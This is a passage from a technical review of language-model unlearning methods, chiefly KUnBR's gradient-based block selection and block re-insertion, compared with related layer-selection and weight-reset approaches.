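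They first insert the retain model's hidden state at layer $l$ into the full model, at the positions where the full model is about to produce the key words of the answer. They then measure how far the log-probability of those words falls, and call the average drop $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$. A large drop means that the full model's hidden state at that layer held knowledge that the retain model lacks. They ignore layers where the drop is 0.05 or less in later steps.

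Next they repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's hidden states, which gives $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$. If unlearning erased the fact, the two drops should be about equal. If the fact is still encoded, the full model can read it from the inserted state and $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ stays near zero. The score for one fact is

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}} \cdot r_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}, \qquad r_l = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}\right)\right),$$

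where 0 means intact and 1 means erased as fully as in the retain model.

Lee and colleagues checked the score on 30 models that had trained on the forget set and 30 that had not. Given a random model from each group, the score ranked the two correctly about 97% of the time. The figure was 65% for centred kernel alignment, a measure of hidden-state similarity that Xu and colleagues partly rely on, and guessing would give 50%. A depth of 0.77 best separated the two groups.

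They then scored 150 unlearned versions of the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, made by applying eight methods to TOFU's data about invented authors. For each method they picked the version with the best balance of forgetting, privacy and general capability. Gradient difference, the method KUnBR builds on, scored 0.515, NPO 0.619 and RMU 0.667. Training the model to reply "I don't know" scored only 0.251. Most methods scored below 0.77 but well above zero, so they had done more than hide intact knowledge. By contrast, *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into simpler features, and finds that most approximate methods only suppress information and leave it recoverable in intermediate layers.

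The layer-by-layer ratios $r_l$ are more relevant to cover layers than the overall score. If a few layers hid an otherwise intact fact, the ratio should be near 0 below them and jump towards 1 above them. Lee and colleagues print the figures for one fact, that an author writes "historical fiction", in a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer:

| Layer | Drop with retain model's state | Drop with unlearned model's state | Ratio |
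|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 |
| 15 (last) | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

The ratio rises slowly and only slightly, even by the last layer. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues feed the model the correct answer up to the key words, so it never has the chance to refuse. The example therefore shows that refusal left the fact almost untouched, but it doesn't show any layer hiding it. A similar breakdown for gradient difference would test the hypothesis better.

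Depth also varies from fact to fact. In another model trained to say "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.624 on average, while names, titles and every other type of answer scored below 0.05. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the layer by which an answer is complete varies widely between inputs. A single set of cover layers for the whole forget set would have to hide facts that form at quite different depths.

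The score has some weaknesses. Because the full model contains the facts, its later layers may be able to retrieve an answer from the rest of the question even when the inserted state contains nothing useful. The comparison with the retain model corrects for much of this, but it also excludes layers where inserting the retain model's state does no harm, such as layers 0 to 4 in the example. The score also counts a hidden state as erased if unlearning has only ruined it, because the ratio is capped at 1. Lee and colleagues tested the score only on fine-tuned facts, which may be easier to remove than pretrained ones.

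Pretrained knowledge usually has no retain model. Lee and colleagues therefore tried ranking their 150 models by the average of $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ alone, and the order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.994). This simpler measure needs only the original and the unlearned model, so researchers could apply it to KUnBR, which was not one of the eight methods.

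## Choosing which blocks to re-train

After pre-unlearning, KUnBR re-trains only some of the model's blocks. Guo and colleagues choose them by knowledge density, a gradient-based score that they treat as a measure of how much forget-set knowledge each layer holds.

### From gradients to a list of blocks

For each forget-set question $x$ with answer $y$, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's weights. They add up the absolute values of its entries (the L1 norm) and average the result over the forget set:

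$$K_l = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\lVert \nabla_{\theta_l} L(x,y;\theta) \rVert_1\right],$$

where $\theta_l$ stands for the weights of layer $l$. Because the absolute values come before the average, two questions that pull a weight in opposite directions both add to the score and don't cancel out. No weights change during this step.

Guo and colleagues then express each layer's density as a share $k_l$ of the total over all $H$ layers. They group the layers into $M$ blocks of $N = \lfloor H/M \rfloor$ consecutive layers and add up the shares in each block to get its score $B_m$:

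$$k_l = \frac{K_l}{K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_H}, \qquad B_m = \sum_{l \,\in\, \text{block } m} k_l .$$

Dividing every layer by the same total makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't affect the ranking.

Top-K selection takes the $K$ blocks with the highest sums among those that contain neither of the last two layers. Density rises sharply in those two layers, but Guo and colleagues suspect that the rise reflects the layers' role in producing the output rather than more stored knowledge.

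Take a model with 12 layers, $M = 4$, $K = 2$ and these invented densities:

| Block | Layer densities | Sum | Share | Re-train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–3 | 2, 3, 3 | 8 | 13% | No |
| Layers 4–6 | 4, 5, 6 | 15 | 25% | Yes |
| Layers 7–9 | 5, 4, 3 | 12 | 20% | Yes |
| Layers 10–12 | 3, 10, 12 | 25 | 42% | No, contains the last two layers |

Layer 10 drops out along with its neighbours, although its own density is unremarkable.

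Guo and colleagues do not make clear whether the gradients come from the unlearned model or the original. They compute the densities after pre-unlearning and take the blocks from the unlearned model, but they define the score only for "the target LLM".

### What the default setting leaves to the score

Both models in the KUnBR experiments have 32 layers. The default setting, $M = 8$ and $K = 6$, divides them into eight blocks of four layers and re-trains six of the blocks. The exclusion rule removes the last block (layers 29 to 32), so the score only decides which one of the other seven to skip. KUnBR therefore re-trains 24 of the 32 layers, whatever the densities are. This assumes that Guo and colleagues exclude the last block before they pick the top six.

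Choosing six of the seven blocks allows only seven selections, and any two share five blocks. A random choice would match the density-based selection one time in seven and otherwise differ from it by one block. The exclusion rule also removes one block, so it affects the selection as much as the score does. It probably removes the block that the score would rank highest.

With $K = 2$ there would be 21 possible selections, some of which share no blocks, so the score would matter far more. Guo and colleagues tried smaller values of $K$ on the Years dataset, but results at the default setting can show little about whether knowledge density finds the right layers.

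### Does a large gradient mean stored knowledge?

A layer's gradient on the forget set measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the layer's weights, not how much of the knowledge to be forgotten is stored there. However, Guo and colleagues reason that because MLPs store knowledge, a larger gradient means a layer has more to forget.

For a one-token answer, the gradient in layer $l$ splits into two factors:

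$$\nabla_{\theta_l} L = (1-p)\left(\sum_{k \neq y} q_k \nabla_{\theta_l} z_k - \nabla_{\theta_l} z_y\right), \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the right answer, $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $q_k$ is wrong token $k$'s share of the remaining probability. Let $s_l$ be the L1 norm of the expression in brackets. It measures how easily changes in layer $l$ can move the right answer's logit relative to its competitors. Then

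$$K_l = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)\, s_l\right].$$

The factor $1-p$ makes well-known facts slow to unlearn at first, and it also distorts the score. When $s_l$ is similar, a fact the model never learned and guesses from four options ($p = 0.25$) adds 75 times as much to the score as a fact it gives with probability 0.99.

For a single fact this would be harmless, because $1-p$ is the same in every layer and cancels when the densities become shares. But KUnBR averages over the forget set first, so $1-p$ acts as a weight on each fact. Imagine a forget set with nine facts at probability 0.99 and one at 0.10, in a model with two blocks:

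| | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity $s$ for each well-known fact | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Sensitivity $s$ for the little-known fact | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Share when averaging first, as KUnBR does | 34% | 66% |
| Share when normalising each fact first | 66% | 34% |

The little-known fact accounts for 91% of the total score, so KUnBR would choose block B, even though the gradients for the other nine facts are mostly in block A. Converting each fact's gradients to shares of that fact's total before averaging would give all ten facts equal weight.

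The real forget sets contain many questions that the models can't answer. Before unlearning, the Llama model answers 65.6% of WMDP-Deduped and 54.7% of MMLU correctly. If it guesses at random among four options whenever it hasn't learned the answer, it has learned about 54% and 40% of the answers respectively. There is nothing to unlearn for the remaining questions, yet they probably dominate the densities. This should affect Random Birthdays less, since the model answers 99.3% of those questions correctly before unlearning.

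If the gradients come from the model after pre-unlearning, the weighting of facts changes again. Facts that pre-unlearning has suppressed now have a low $p$, so they count much more than facts the model still answers confidently. This could be useful where the suppressed facts are still in the model's parameters, since KUnBR is meant to reach them. However, a fact the model never knew counts just as heavily.

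Another problem is that $s_l$ can be large for reasons unrelated to the forget set, as the surge in the last two layers suggests. Guo and colleagues address this by excluding those layers, but they don't report whether ordinary text would produce a similar ranking of the remaining layers.

### KUnBR's comparison of selection strategies

Guo and colleagues compared their selection with three alternatives and tracked forget accuracy over the course of training:

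- **Head layers**, the blocks nearest the output, produced no significant decline.
- **Bottom layers**, the blocks nearest the input, produced a slight decline.
- **Average**, a uniform selection over all blocks, did slightly better than either, but the decline was unstable and slowed in the last few epochs.
- **Density-based selection** worked best.

They conclude that knowledge density accurately measures how much harmful knowledge each layer contains.

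The comparison supports a weaker conclusion. The head selection includes the last two layers, which the density-based selection always excludes, so the head selection's failure may support the exclusion rule rather than the score. The bottom selection is also hard to interpret. At the default setting, it would consist of the first six blocks, and the density-based selection would include at least five of them. A clear gap between such similar selections would be surprising, so the comparison may have used fewer blocks. If so, it tested the score in a setting where the score matters more, but the result doesn't explain how KUnBR performs by default.

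Forget accuracy is also the wrong measure for a method that aims at deeper forgetting, because re-training the bottom layers, for example, might lower it slowly but more permanently. A better experiment would re-train the same number of blocks in each of three conditions, choosing them by high density, by low density or at random, and compare accuracy after the relearning test.

### Comparing the forget and retain gradients

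Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, propose a layer-selection method called FOM-UL that also takes the retain set into account. They score layer $l$ by

$$\text{Sig}(l) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_l} L_{\text{forget}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_l} L_{\text{retain}} \rVert_2 + \varepsilon},$$

where the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one layer has a forget gradient of 12 and a retain gradient of 12, and another has 5 and 2. A score like knowledge density, which looks only at the forget gradient, would favour the first layer. FOM-UL scores them 1 and 2.5 and so favours the second, where training should do less damage to other knowledge. If the last layers have large gradients on all text, the ratio corrects for this without a special rule. It does not fix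 the problem of little-known facts, which still contribute most of the forget gradient.

FOM-UL first trains a few high-scoring layers and freezes the others. If the model still reproduces too much of the forget set, FOM-UL adds the next-highest-scoring layer. With a loss based on gradient ascent, restricting training this way improved both forgetting and utility on TOFU. For Llama-3.2-1B, remaining memorisation fell from 4.24 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale, and utility on the retain set rose from 2.07 to 2.42, though the original model's utility was 2.90. Ranjan and colleagues also found that training high-scoring layers balanced forgetting and utility better than training early layers alone or an over-expanded set.

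Their figures warrant caution, though, because the original Llama-3.2-1B's scores on all four measures are identical across TOFU, BBC news, the Harry Potter books and a privacy benchmark, down to the standard deviations. Four separate evaluations would be very unlikely to produce the same results. The researchers also acknowledge that the layer scores can vary between prompts and subjects.

### Located weights against random weights

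All of this assumes that knowing where the knowledge is helps. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, using a tenth of TOFU's questions. They ranked the value vectors in the MLPs with three published methods, ran NPO on only the top 10%, and compared the results with NPO on a random 10%. Their score is the area under the curve of retention against forgetting as unlearning gets stronger, so higher is better.

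| How they chose the value vectors | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations: size of the vector's contribution to the MLP output | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex: large forget gradient, in a different direction from the retain gradient | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE: estimated effect on forgetting, with a penalty for harm to retention | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random choice performed best on both models. MemFlex, which is most like knowledge density in that it relies on gradient size, performed worst. In follow-up runs with fewer vectors or with RMU, WAGLE scored slightly above random choice on this measure, but it still did worse than random choice when forgetting was compared at a fixed 5% loss of utility.

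To rule out the possibility that these methods are just bad at finding the right weights, Lee, Hwang and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would go. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, then taught it the forget set while updating only a random 10% of the value vectors. Next they unlearned the forget set by updating either those same vectors or a different random 10%. They repeated this with four unlearning methods, two models and five random seeds, and found no significant difference in any comparison (every p-value was above 0.3). For example, NPO on the Llama model scored 0.619 with the same vectors and 0.625 with different ones. The survey by Ren and colleagues cites these results as a challenge to the idea of localised unlearning.

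The experiment also matters for KUnBR because the training hid the facts without removing them. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained the wrong vectors, the ones that held the facts never changed, so the facts must still have been there. The scores were based on the model's answers rather than a relearning test, so they couldn't show whether the facts were hidden or removed. The experiment shows that training can suppress knowledge about equally well from many places in the model, which fits the idea of cover layers, but it doesn't show that location is irrelevant to removing the knowledge.

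In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing removal. They continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups supplied the forget set. The unlearning methods they compared included an "oracle" that applied gradient difference only to the weights holding the forget-set details.

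Another test measured how well each method's weight changes picked out the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the oracle scored 0.915. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, forgot almost as well as the oracle but scored only 0.515. No method except the oracle located the details well.

Boglioni and colleagues next ran an attack similar to the relearning test. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on details of other people, then tried 200 times to extract each of 100 forgotten profiles. For email addresses, the oracle leaked the fewest profiles, while MemFlex and AlphaEdit, a method that edits selected MLP weights, leaked many. But SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone and driver's licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

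This is the best evidence that training the right weights makes forgetting last, and it uses the same training rule as KUnBR. But SimNPO differs from the oracle in both its loss and the weights it changes. Running gradient difference on an equal number of wrong weights would separate the two effects. The result also offers little support for choosing whole layers, because Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's weights at random, so almost every layer held about the same share of the knowledge. They add that ordinary models may not store memories in one place either.

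### Different layers for different tasks

Even if location matters, a single ranking of layers may not suit every forget set. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) uses a model with six layers and 31 million weights, trained entirely on artificial facts. Each of 120,000 subjects has six attributes, and each attribute takes one of 400 values. The model is small enough that Iofinova and Alistarh could change facts by fine-tuning every possible subset of layers, using the MLPs, the attention parts or both.

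Training one layer was enough to change a single fact, and training each extra layer tended to damage the model's other knowledge. But when ten facts were changed at once, training more layers generally helped preserve that knowledge, especially if they included the last layer or the first layer's MLP. Layers that work well for a small forget set may therefore be a poor choice for a large one.

In another version of the data, one attribute completely determined a second. Iofinova and Alistarh trained the model to give the same value of the first attribute for every subject, which erased that information from its answers. With low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change, the second attribute either mostly disappeared or survived almost untouched, depending on which layers they trained. When the second attribute survived, the original information was still recoverable.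 This is the clearest sign in *Behemoth* that the choice of layers can affect how deeply a model forgets, though a tiny model trained on random facts is very different from Llama 3.

They also tested whether activation patching could identify the best layers in advance. It pointed towards the first MLP, which was the best place to apply ROME, a method that directly rewrites MLP weights. However, it largely missed the last layers, where fine-tuning did the least damage. The best layer depended on the editing method as well as on where the information was.

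Kim and colleagues choose a layer for each token of an answer to be forgotten. Their method, TULIP, applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at every layer and finds the earliest layer at which the correct token ranks first and stays first in all later layers. Training then removes the part of that hidden state that points towards the token. The forget loss updates only the layers up to that point, so the later layers, which turn the answer into words, stay largely unchanged. A retain loss protects the hidden states at all layers.

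Forget quality is the result of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. A value near 0 means the two models clearly differ, and higher values mean the test finds less difference. After unlearning 5% of TOFU's fictional authors from Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP reached 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the best rival method and 0.14 for RMU. Even the best fixed layer, used for all inputs, gave worse results, although that comparison rests on a single run. On WMDP's biology questions, TULIP lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0%, while RMU lowered it to 45.2%.

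TULIP chooses where to measure the forget loss and doesn't identify which weights store the fact, so its success is compatible with the random-weight experiments. That success suggests that averaging over the whole forget set makes KUnBR somewhat less effective. But when Kim and colleagues added their layer selection to gradient difference, it mainly improved retention. Utility rose from 0.80 to 0.94, while forget quality stayed close to zero, at about 0.0001.

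## Extracting, grafting, re-training and returning a block

After KUnBR selects its blocks, it re-trains each one inside the original model and then returns it to the unlearned model. The surrounding layers never went through unlearning and stay frozen during re-training, so Guo and colleagues expect no cover layers to interfere.

### The procedure

1. Copy the original model and run gradient difference on all the copy's weights. The copy is now the unlearned model. Keep the original too.
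2. Compute the knowledge density of each layer on the forget set. List the $K$ blocks with the highest scores, leaving out any block that contains one of the last two layers.
3. Copy the first block on the list from the unlearned model into the same position in a fresh copy of the original. This is the grafted model.
4. Freeze everything in the grafted model except that block.
5. Run gradient difference on the grafted model, using the forget set and the retain set. Only the block's weights change.
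6. Copy the re-trained block back into the unlearned model in place of the old version, and discard the rest of the grafted model.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for each remaining block on the list. The unlearned model is then finished.

The written description of step 3 is ambiguous because inserting "these blocks" into the original could mean inserting all of them at once. The diagram in Guo and colleagues' conference version shows one block being inserted per iteration. If all six default blocks were inserted together, 24 of the grafted model's 32 layers would come from the unlearned model and only 8 from the original.

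### Two iterations, block by block

Suppose a 32-layer model has eight blocks and the scores rule out block 1. The last block is never eligible, so KUnBR re-trains blocks 2 to 7. In the table, O3 is block 3 of the original model, U3 is the same block after pre-unlearning, and R3 is the block after re-training.

| Stage | Grafted model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-unlearning finished | None yet | U1 U2 U3 U4 U5 U6 U7 U8 |
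| Block 2 inserted | O1 U2 O3 O4 O5 O6 O7 O8 | No change |
| Block 2 re-trained | O1 R2 O3 O4 O5 O6 O7 O8 | No change |
| Block 2 returned | Discarded | U1 R2 U3 U4 U5 U6 U7 U8 |
| Block 3 inserted | O1 O2 U3 O4 O5 O6 O7 O8 | No change |
| Block 3 re-trained | O1 O2 R3 O4 O5 O6 O7 O8 | No change |
| Block 3 returned | Discarded | U1 R2 R3 U4 U5 U6 U7 U8 |

After four more iterations the model consists of U1 R2 R3 R4 R5 R6 R7 U8.

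The second grafted model contains O2, not R2, so re-training block 2 in the first iteration does not affect the training of block 3. The blocks could therefore be re-trained in any order, or at the same time on six machines. After pre-unlearning, the unlearned model only stores blocks and is not trained again as a whole.

This assumes that KUnBR scores the blocks only once. Guo and colleagues don't state this explicitly, and they call the selection "dynamic". But their diagram shows the scoring as a separate step before the loop, which then works through the remaining blocks on the list. If an implementation recomputed the densities after returning each block, the blocks already re-trained could influence which block came next. At the default setting this would make little difference, because the list leaves out only one of the seven eligible blocks.

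Some weights, such as the table that turns tokens into hidden states and the matrix that produces the logits, belong to no block. Pre-unlearning trains all the model's parameters, so the finished model should contain the pre-unlearned versions of these weights, while the grafted models use the original versions.

### Settings and training time

Besides the default $M = 8$ and $K = 6$, Guo and colleagues list the settings below, and they timed each method on the Years dataset with a single Nvidia A800 GPU, leaving out the time spent on evaluation:

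| Method | Learning rate | Retain coefficient | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 24 |
| Gradient difference | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 20 |
| KUnBR | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 17 |
| NPO | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Not given | 16 |
| RMU | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 9 |
| Random incorrect answers | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 8 |

KUnBR and the gradient difference baseline use the same learning rate, but KUnBR's retain coefficient is ten times smaller, so its retain term restrains forgetting less. Comparing the two methods therefore measures the combined effect of re-insertion and a weaker retain term. Running gradient difference with KUnBR's coefficient of 0.1 would separate the two effects.

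Every method also has 24 warm-up steps. These are probably the first steps of training, over which the learning rate is commonly raised gradually. Guo and colleagues also call pre-unlearning a "warm-up" phase, but the baselines list the same number of steps and have no pre-unlearning. If the 24 steps do refer to the learning rate, the length of pre-unlearning is unknown, as is the number of steps each block gets. It is also unclear whether the coefficient of 0.1 applies to pre-unlearning or only to the grafted models. Anyone re-implementing KUnBR would have to choose these values.

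The entry for gradient ascent is also odd. Plain gradient ascent has no retain term, so a coefficient of 1 should have no meaning there. Gradient ascent also took longer than gradient difference, even though gradient difference processes retain examples as well as forget examples. The methods probably ran for different numbers of steps, which would make the times a poor guide to their efficiency.

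KUnBR took 15% less time than gradient difference. The conference version gives the saving as 29.2%, which is relative to gradient ascent. Either saving seems surprising for a method that starts by running gradient difference on the whole model and then trains six blocks in turn.

Freezing explains part of the speed. In a training step, the forward pass computes the answer and the backward pass computes the gradients. The backward pass usually costs about twice as much, with half of that going on sending the signal back through each layer and half on the gradients of the layer's own weights. If one layer's forward pass costs 1 unit, a full step on 32 layers costs about 96. For a grafted model in which only block $m$ can change, the cost is roughly

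$$\underbrace{32}_{\text{forward}} + \underbrace{(36 - 4m)}_{\text{signal back to the block}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{the block's own gradients}} = 72 - 4m,$$

because the signal can stop once it has passed through the block, and only four layers need weight gradients. The average for blocks 2 to 7 is 54 units, or 56% of a full step.

That alone wouldn't make six rounds of training fast. KUnBR is fast mainly because it trains each block briefly. Even if the grafted models had used all 17 minutes, they could have run only about one and a half times as many steps as gradient difference ran in 20 minutes, assuming equal batch sizes. Divided among six blocks, that is about a quarter of gradient difference's steps for each block, and the actual number must be lower because pre-unlearning took some of the time.

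### What the finished model contains

Every block in the finished model has been re-trained, but each was trained to forget in a grafted model whose other blocks were all original. Block 4, for example, now runs entirely with blocks that it was never trained alongside.

The retain loss protected the grafted models, but no step measures the retain or forget loss on the assembled model. The blocks presumably still fit together because the learning rate is tiny and they all come from the same original model, though small mismatches in six blocks could add up and harm general capability. A short round of joint training at the end would let the blocks adjust to each other. But if that round also trained the model to forget, it would be ordinary gradient difference on the whole model, which Guo and colleagues blame for creating cover layers.

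The last block, layers 29 to 32, comes from pre-unlearning unchanged because the exclusion rule keeps it out of every grafted model. It includes the final layers, where Hong and colleagues found that restoring the original MLP coefficients brought back most of the original output. If pre-unlearning creates a cover there, the finished model still has it. Guo and colleagues present re-insertion as a way to disrupt cover layers, but it does not change the block where their own account gives the most reason to expect one.

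Low forget accuracy could therefore come partly from the last block masking knowledge that remains in the re-trained blocks. Putting the original last block into the finished model without further training would test this, but Guo and colleagues do not report doing so.

The share of the model that this rule excludes from re-training depends on block size. With $M = 4$, the excluded block has eight layers, a quarter of the model, while with 16 or 32 blocks the rule excludes only the last two layers. At $M = 4$ and $K = 3$, only three blocks are eligible and KUnBR re-trains them all, so the density scores don't affect which blocks it selects.

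### Fine-tuning or re-training part of a model

Unlearning methods often train a few layers while the others stay frozen. RMU does this, as do Ranjan and colleagues' FOM-UL and step 5 of KUnBR. In ordinary partial fine-tuning, though, the model keeps the frozen layers, so the trained layers adapt to the layers they will stay with. KUnBR uses its frozen layers only temporarily, while it re-trains a block. If it skipped pre-unlearning and re-trained only one block, it would be ordinary partial fine-tuning of the original model.

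Two older methods re-train only the last $k$ layers, those nearest the output, using the retain set but not the forget set. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) proposed them as baselines for image classifiers in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*. EU-k (exact unlearning) resets these layers and trains them from scratch, with all earlier layers frozen. CF-k (catastrophic forgetting) continues training them from their current weights, in the hope that the model will forget the data it is no longer trained on.

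Goel and colleagues first made a 20-layer classifier forget one of five classes of images:

| Method | Deleted-class training images still recognised | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.0% | None |
| CF-k, last layer | 18.3% | 4.4 seconds |
| EU-k, last layer | 9.6% | 9.4 seconds |
| CF-k, last 10 layers | 15.6% | 5.2 seconds |
| EU-k, last 10 layers | 2.0% | 10.8 seconds |
| Full retraining | 0.0% | 12.3 seconds |

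Changing the last layer alone looked nearly sufficient, so they devised a harder test. Before training, they swapped the labels on some images from two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then applied the unlearning methods to the mislabelled images and checked whether the model still confused the two classes. In 110-layer classifiers, much of the confusion remained when they retrained only the last layer from scratch, and it shrank gradually as they retrained more layers. The earlier layers had evidently kept information about the deleted images. The harder test revealed shallow unlearning that the easier measure had missed, as the relearning test did for language models.

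EU-k freezes the early layers and resets and re-trains those nearest the output, whereas KUnBR by default re-trains most early and middle layers and leaves the last block as it was after pre-unlearning. The layers that EU-k resets contain nothing from the forget set when their training begins, and can only learn it from what the frozen layers pass on. KUnBR's blocks start from weights that the forget-set knowledge helped to shape, and nothing guarantees that further training will remove that knowledge. The drawback of EU-k is that rebuilding the last layers of a language model from scratch would take something like its original pretraining data.

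### Resetting scattered weights

RELOAD resets individual weights wherever they are in the model. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a method for organisations that want to delete a person's data immediately and unlearn it later. The organisation keeps only the total gradient from the end of training. Subtracting the gradient on the retained data from this total gives the gradient on the deleted data, $g_f$, because the total loss is the sum of the losses on individual examples.

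RELOAD first takes one step of gradient ascent with $g_f$. It then gives each weight $k$ a "knowledge value",

$$\text{KV}_k = \frac{|g_{f,k}| + \varepsilon}{|g_{\text{all},k}| + \varepsilon},$$

where $g_{\text{all}}$ is the gradient on all the training data and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. It resets the weights with the lowest values and fine-tunes the model on retained data to repair the damage.

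RELOAD's score rests on the opposite assumption to KUnBR's. Newatia and colleagues take a relatively small forget gradient as a sign that a weight holds the knowledge, since training has already fitted that weight to the forget examples, while Guo and colleagues take a large gradient as the sign. Well-known facts produce small gradients, which gives some support to RELOAD's assumption. The two scores aren't exact opposites, however, because RELOAD compares individual weights and divides the forget gradient by the gradient on all data.

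In one experiment, Newatia and colleagues made an image classifier forget the digit 8. After the ascent step, the model still gave 8 the highest probability for an image of an 8, and its prediction changed only after the reset. In another, they made a 100-class classifier forget a random tenth of its training images. RELOAD's accuracy on those images differed from a fully retrained model's by 0.3 points, while CF-k's differed by 18.

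For language models, the evidence is more mixed. RELOAD took eight minutes on Llama-2-7B and changed less than 7% of the weights. When the task was to forget 1% of TOFU's invented authors, it reached a forget quality of 0.40 and slightly improved the model's utility. With 5% or 10% of the authors, it still forgot them but failed to restore utility, which Newatia and colleagues attribute to having at most 195 samples for the repair. KUnBR lacks this repair step, in which RELOAD trains the whole altered model before finishing so that the reset weights and the others can adapt to each other.

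### Stitching and merging

The grafted model resembles a stitched model, which joins parts of different networks. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced trainable stitching layers in 2015, according to *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), and later researchers used stitching to test whether separately trained networks learn similar representations. The trainable layer translates one network's hidden states into a form the other can use. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses a learned mapping between language models from the same family, so that a computation can start in one model and finish in another.

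Even quite different models can work together this way. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses a small two-layer network to join DINOv2, trained only on images, to SigLIP2, trained on images and text. Combined in that order, they could outperform both original models on a satellite-image classification task. Training the connecting network to match features at the end of the model worked better than training it to match them at the join.

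KUnBR adds no connecting layer and has less need of one, because the inserted block is a slightly altered version of the block it replaces. The closest published construction is in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025), which replaces a range of layers in one transformer with the corresponding layers of another, also without a connecting layer. Researchers usually stitch models together to study or use the combined model, but KUnBR does so only to train the inserted block, which it then removes.

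Model merging is closer to the final assembly. It combines the weights of separately trained models with a common ancestor, usually by averaging them or by adding up the changes each one learned. The finished KUnBR model fits the second description. Let $\theta_U$ be the weights after pre-unlearning, $S$ the set of selected blocks, and $\delta_m$ the change that re-training made to block $m$, with zeros for all other weights. Then

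$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_U + \sum_{m \in S} \delta_m .$$

Each $\delta_m$ in KUnBR changes a different block, so two of them can't push the same weight in opposite directions, as changes can in ordinary merging. They can still interfere through the hidden states, since each block receives the output of earlier blocks. Each $\delta_m$ was also learned in a grafted model made mostly of original weights, but KUnBR adds it to $\theta_U$.

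## How re-insertion changes the gradients

Guo and colleagues justify re-insertion by arguing that cover layers obstruct the forget-set gradient on its way back to the layers that still hold the knowledge, and that placing a block in the original model lets the gradient through again. They don't write out or measure this gradient. The algebra partly supports them, since a later layer can obstruct the gradient, but hiding a fact can also make its gradient larger.

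### The gradient as a product

Let $h_m$ be the hidden state that leaves block $m$, and $z$ the logits that the model computes after its last block, $M$. By the chain rule, the gradient on the block's weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_m} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}}_{\text{output error}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_M}\, J_M J_{M-1} \cdots J_{m+1}}_{\text{later layers}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\partial h_m}{\partial \theta_m}}_{\text{the block itself}}, \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}} .$$

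Each $J_k$ is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in block $k$'s output changes when a number in its input changes slightly. The output error is the list of token probabilities with 1 subtracted from the right answer's entry, so that entry has size $1-p$.

Moving a block from the unlearned model into the original leaves the block's own weights as they were, but it can change all three factors:

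| Factor | In the unlearned model | In the grafted model |
|---|---|---|
| Output error | Large, if the model no longer gives the answer | Small, if the original layers bring the answer back |
| Later layers | Jacobians of unlearned layers | Jacobians of original layers |
| The block itself | Input comes from unlearned layers | Input comes from original layers |

Obstruction comes only from the layers after a block, and grafting replaces more of these layers for earlier blocks. At the default setting of eight blocks, block 2 has six blocks after it and block 7 has one. If pre-unlearning had created a cover in block 3, no cover would lie between blocks 4 to 7 and the output, so grafting would help those blocks mainly by changing their input.

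### A fact behind a small weight

The smallest model that can hide a fact has two weights:

$$z = w_2 w_1 x, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial w_1} = w_2 x .$$

Suppose the logit of the right answer is $z = w_2 w_1 x$, where $w_1$ stores the fact and $w_2$ passes it on. Let $x = 1$, and let $w_2 = 1$ in the original model. If unlearning cuts $w_2$ to 0.05 and leaves $w_1$ alone, the logit and its derivative with respect to $w_1$ both shrink to a twentieth of their old values. For the same output error, the gradient on $w_1$ is therefore a twentieth as large, and further training barely moves the weight that stores the fact. Grafting $w_1$ into the original model pairs it with $w_2 = 1$ again, which restores the gradient.

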